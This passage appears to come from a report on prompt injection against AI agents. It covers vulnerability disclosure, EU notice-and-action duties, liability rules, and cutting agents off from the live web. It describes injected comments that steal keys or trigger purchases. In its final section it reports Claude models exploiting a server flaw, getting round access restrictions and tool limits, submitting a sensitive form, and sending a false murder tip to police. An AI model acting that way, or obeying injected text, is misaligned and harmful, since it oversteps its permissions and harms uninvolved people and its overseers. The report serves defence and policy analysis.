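A CVE is easiest to write when there is a specific defect and a version that fixes it. Whether an injection works depends partly on how a model responds to text, and the remedy may be a longer warning or a revised system prompt that only makes the attack less likely to work. The Next Web points out that the industry has no established framework for disclosing such flaws. This explains some of the hesitation to issue CVEs, but it is a weak excuse in the Comment and Control cases, where people were running identifiable versions of the tools and Anthropic had rated its flaw critical.

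When a company fixes a flaw quietly, vulnerability scanners don't flag the old version and security teams have nothing to track. The teams also have no reason to look for earlier attacks. This is a particular problem with agents, because a stolen key or a planted note can remain useful to an attacker after the update. Even a public advisory may leave out the injection, as the one for Cline's altered package did.

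A detailed disclosure may also help attackers while people are still updating, and a CVE marked as fixed can give false confidence if a reworded injection still works. An advisory could avoid most of these problems by listing the affected versions and the permissions to remove, without including the injection.

### The duty to act on notices in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires companies that host users' content to let anyone report illegal material electronically. The person reporting has to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and normally provide a name and email address. The company must confirm receipt, make a timely and careful decision, and tell that person the result, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for the decision. If the company removes the content, it generally has to give the author its reasons.

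This duty covers only illegal content, and some content that steers an agent is legal. The Act's definition includes information that breaks the law through its connection with an unlawful activity. A comment written to steal passwords would therefore probably qualify, but a line asking AI systems for a poem about corn probably would not.

Hosting companies aren't liable for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act promptly once they learn of it. A notice gives them that knowledge only if a careful reviewer could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This test is hard to meet when the post looks ordinary and matters only to an agent with a stored instruction. A copy of the log showing what the agent read and did next would make the notice much stronger.

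The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post, so it doesn't require a platform to search for injections that nobody has reported. All but the smallest companies have to publish the median time they take to act on notices, but they don't have to give a separate figure for text aimed at AI agents. A hobby site such as DseWiki may be outside the Act, because the Act applies to services normally provided for payment.

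### Liability when an agent obeys a stranger

The person who wrote the text is the most obvious one to hold responsible. In Britain, it is a crime to make a computer perform a function with intent to access data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offender doesn't have to log in, so posting an injection to steal keys could well qualify. The law is less clear about text that only changes a recommendation, or about a site owner whose anti-scraping instruction spoils a visitor's work.

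Victims often can't find whoever wrote the injected instructions, and may turn to the organisation whose agent caused the damage. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But no stranger had tampered with that chatbot. When an organisation is also the victim of an injection, a court would probably ask whether it had taken reasonable precautions, and there is little precedent on what those are for an AI agent. A project that ignored Anthropic's warning to use its review tool only on trusted pull requests might be in a weak position, though it could reply that the tool should have enforced that limit.

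Suppose a stranger's comment leads an agent to order goods from an honest shop. The laws of most American states allow software to form a contract without a person reviewing it, so the shop could argue that the sale is valid, while the customer could argue that nobody authorised it. If the seller was a scammer who wrote the comment, their claim would be much weaker, because courts don't normally enforce a sale obtained by fraud.

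Developers will face stricter rules in the EU, where a revised product liability directive treats software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer whose defective product injures someone can't reduce its liability just because a third party contributed to the damage, which could matter a good deal in injection cases. The injured person would still have to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult when every known model sometimes follows injected instructions. The directive also covers only harm to people, their property and their private data, so someone whose agent paid for a fake licence would probably have no claim.

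Host platforms have the strongest protection from liability. American law generally doesn't treat them as the publisher of what their users write, and the Digital Services Act protects them until they know about illegal content. This seems reasonable for an injection in an ordinary comment, since the platform doesn't know which agents will read it or what they can do.

### Disconnecting the agent

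An organisation can also cut its agents off from the live web, so that new posts can't reach them. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic did this for all its internal evaluations, because of what its own models had done on other people's websites and not because of an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
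- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
- It evaded limits on the tool it used to fetch pages.

Anthropic considers the effects minimal, but it was slow to discover at least one. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam. If a company may need ten weeks to notice what an agent has done, disconnecting the agent is a sensible precaution while the company improves its monitoring.

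Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case it described. That is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and Rijo notes that the company doesn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed.

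The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also no longer switches on internet access as standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched it on for a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of its 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

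Disconnecting a hijacked agent would stop it from receiving new orders, wherever the attacker posted them, and from sending stolen data to an outside server. It would not remove a stored instruction, so the owner would still have to check the agent's memory and settings before reconnecting it. A disconnected agent that works from saved web pages could also read an old injection in one of them, although the attacker couldn't update it.

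Anthropic's suspension covers internal evaluations, so customers can still use browsing. The main drawback is that some tests deliberately used the internet to grade Claude on real-world tasks, and saved pages are only a partial substitute. Most other organisations would lose more by disconnecting their agents, because an agent that compares suppliers or answers bug reports has to read current pages. For everyday use, they would probably do better to restrict what the agent can post, log in to or run, and disconnect it completely only when they suspect someone else is steering it.
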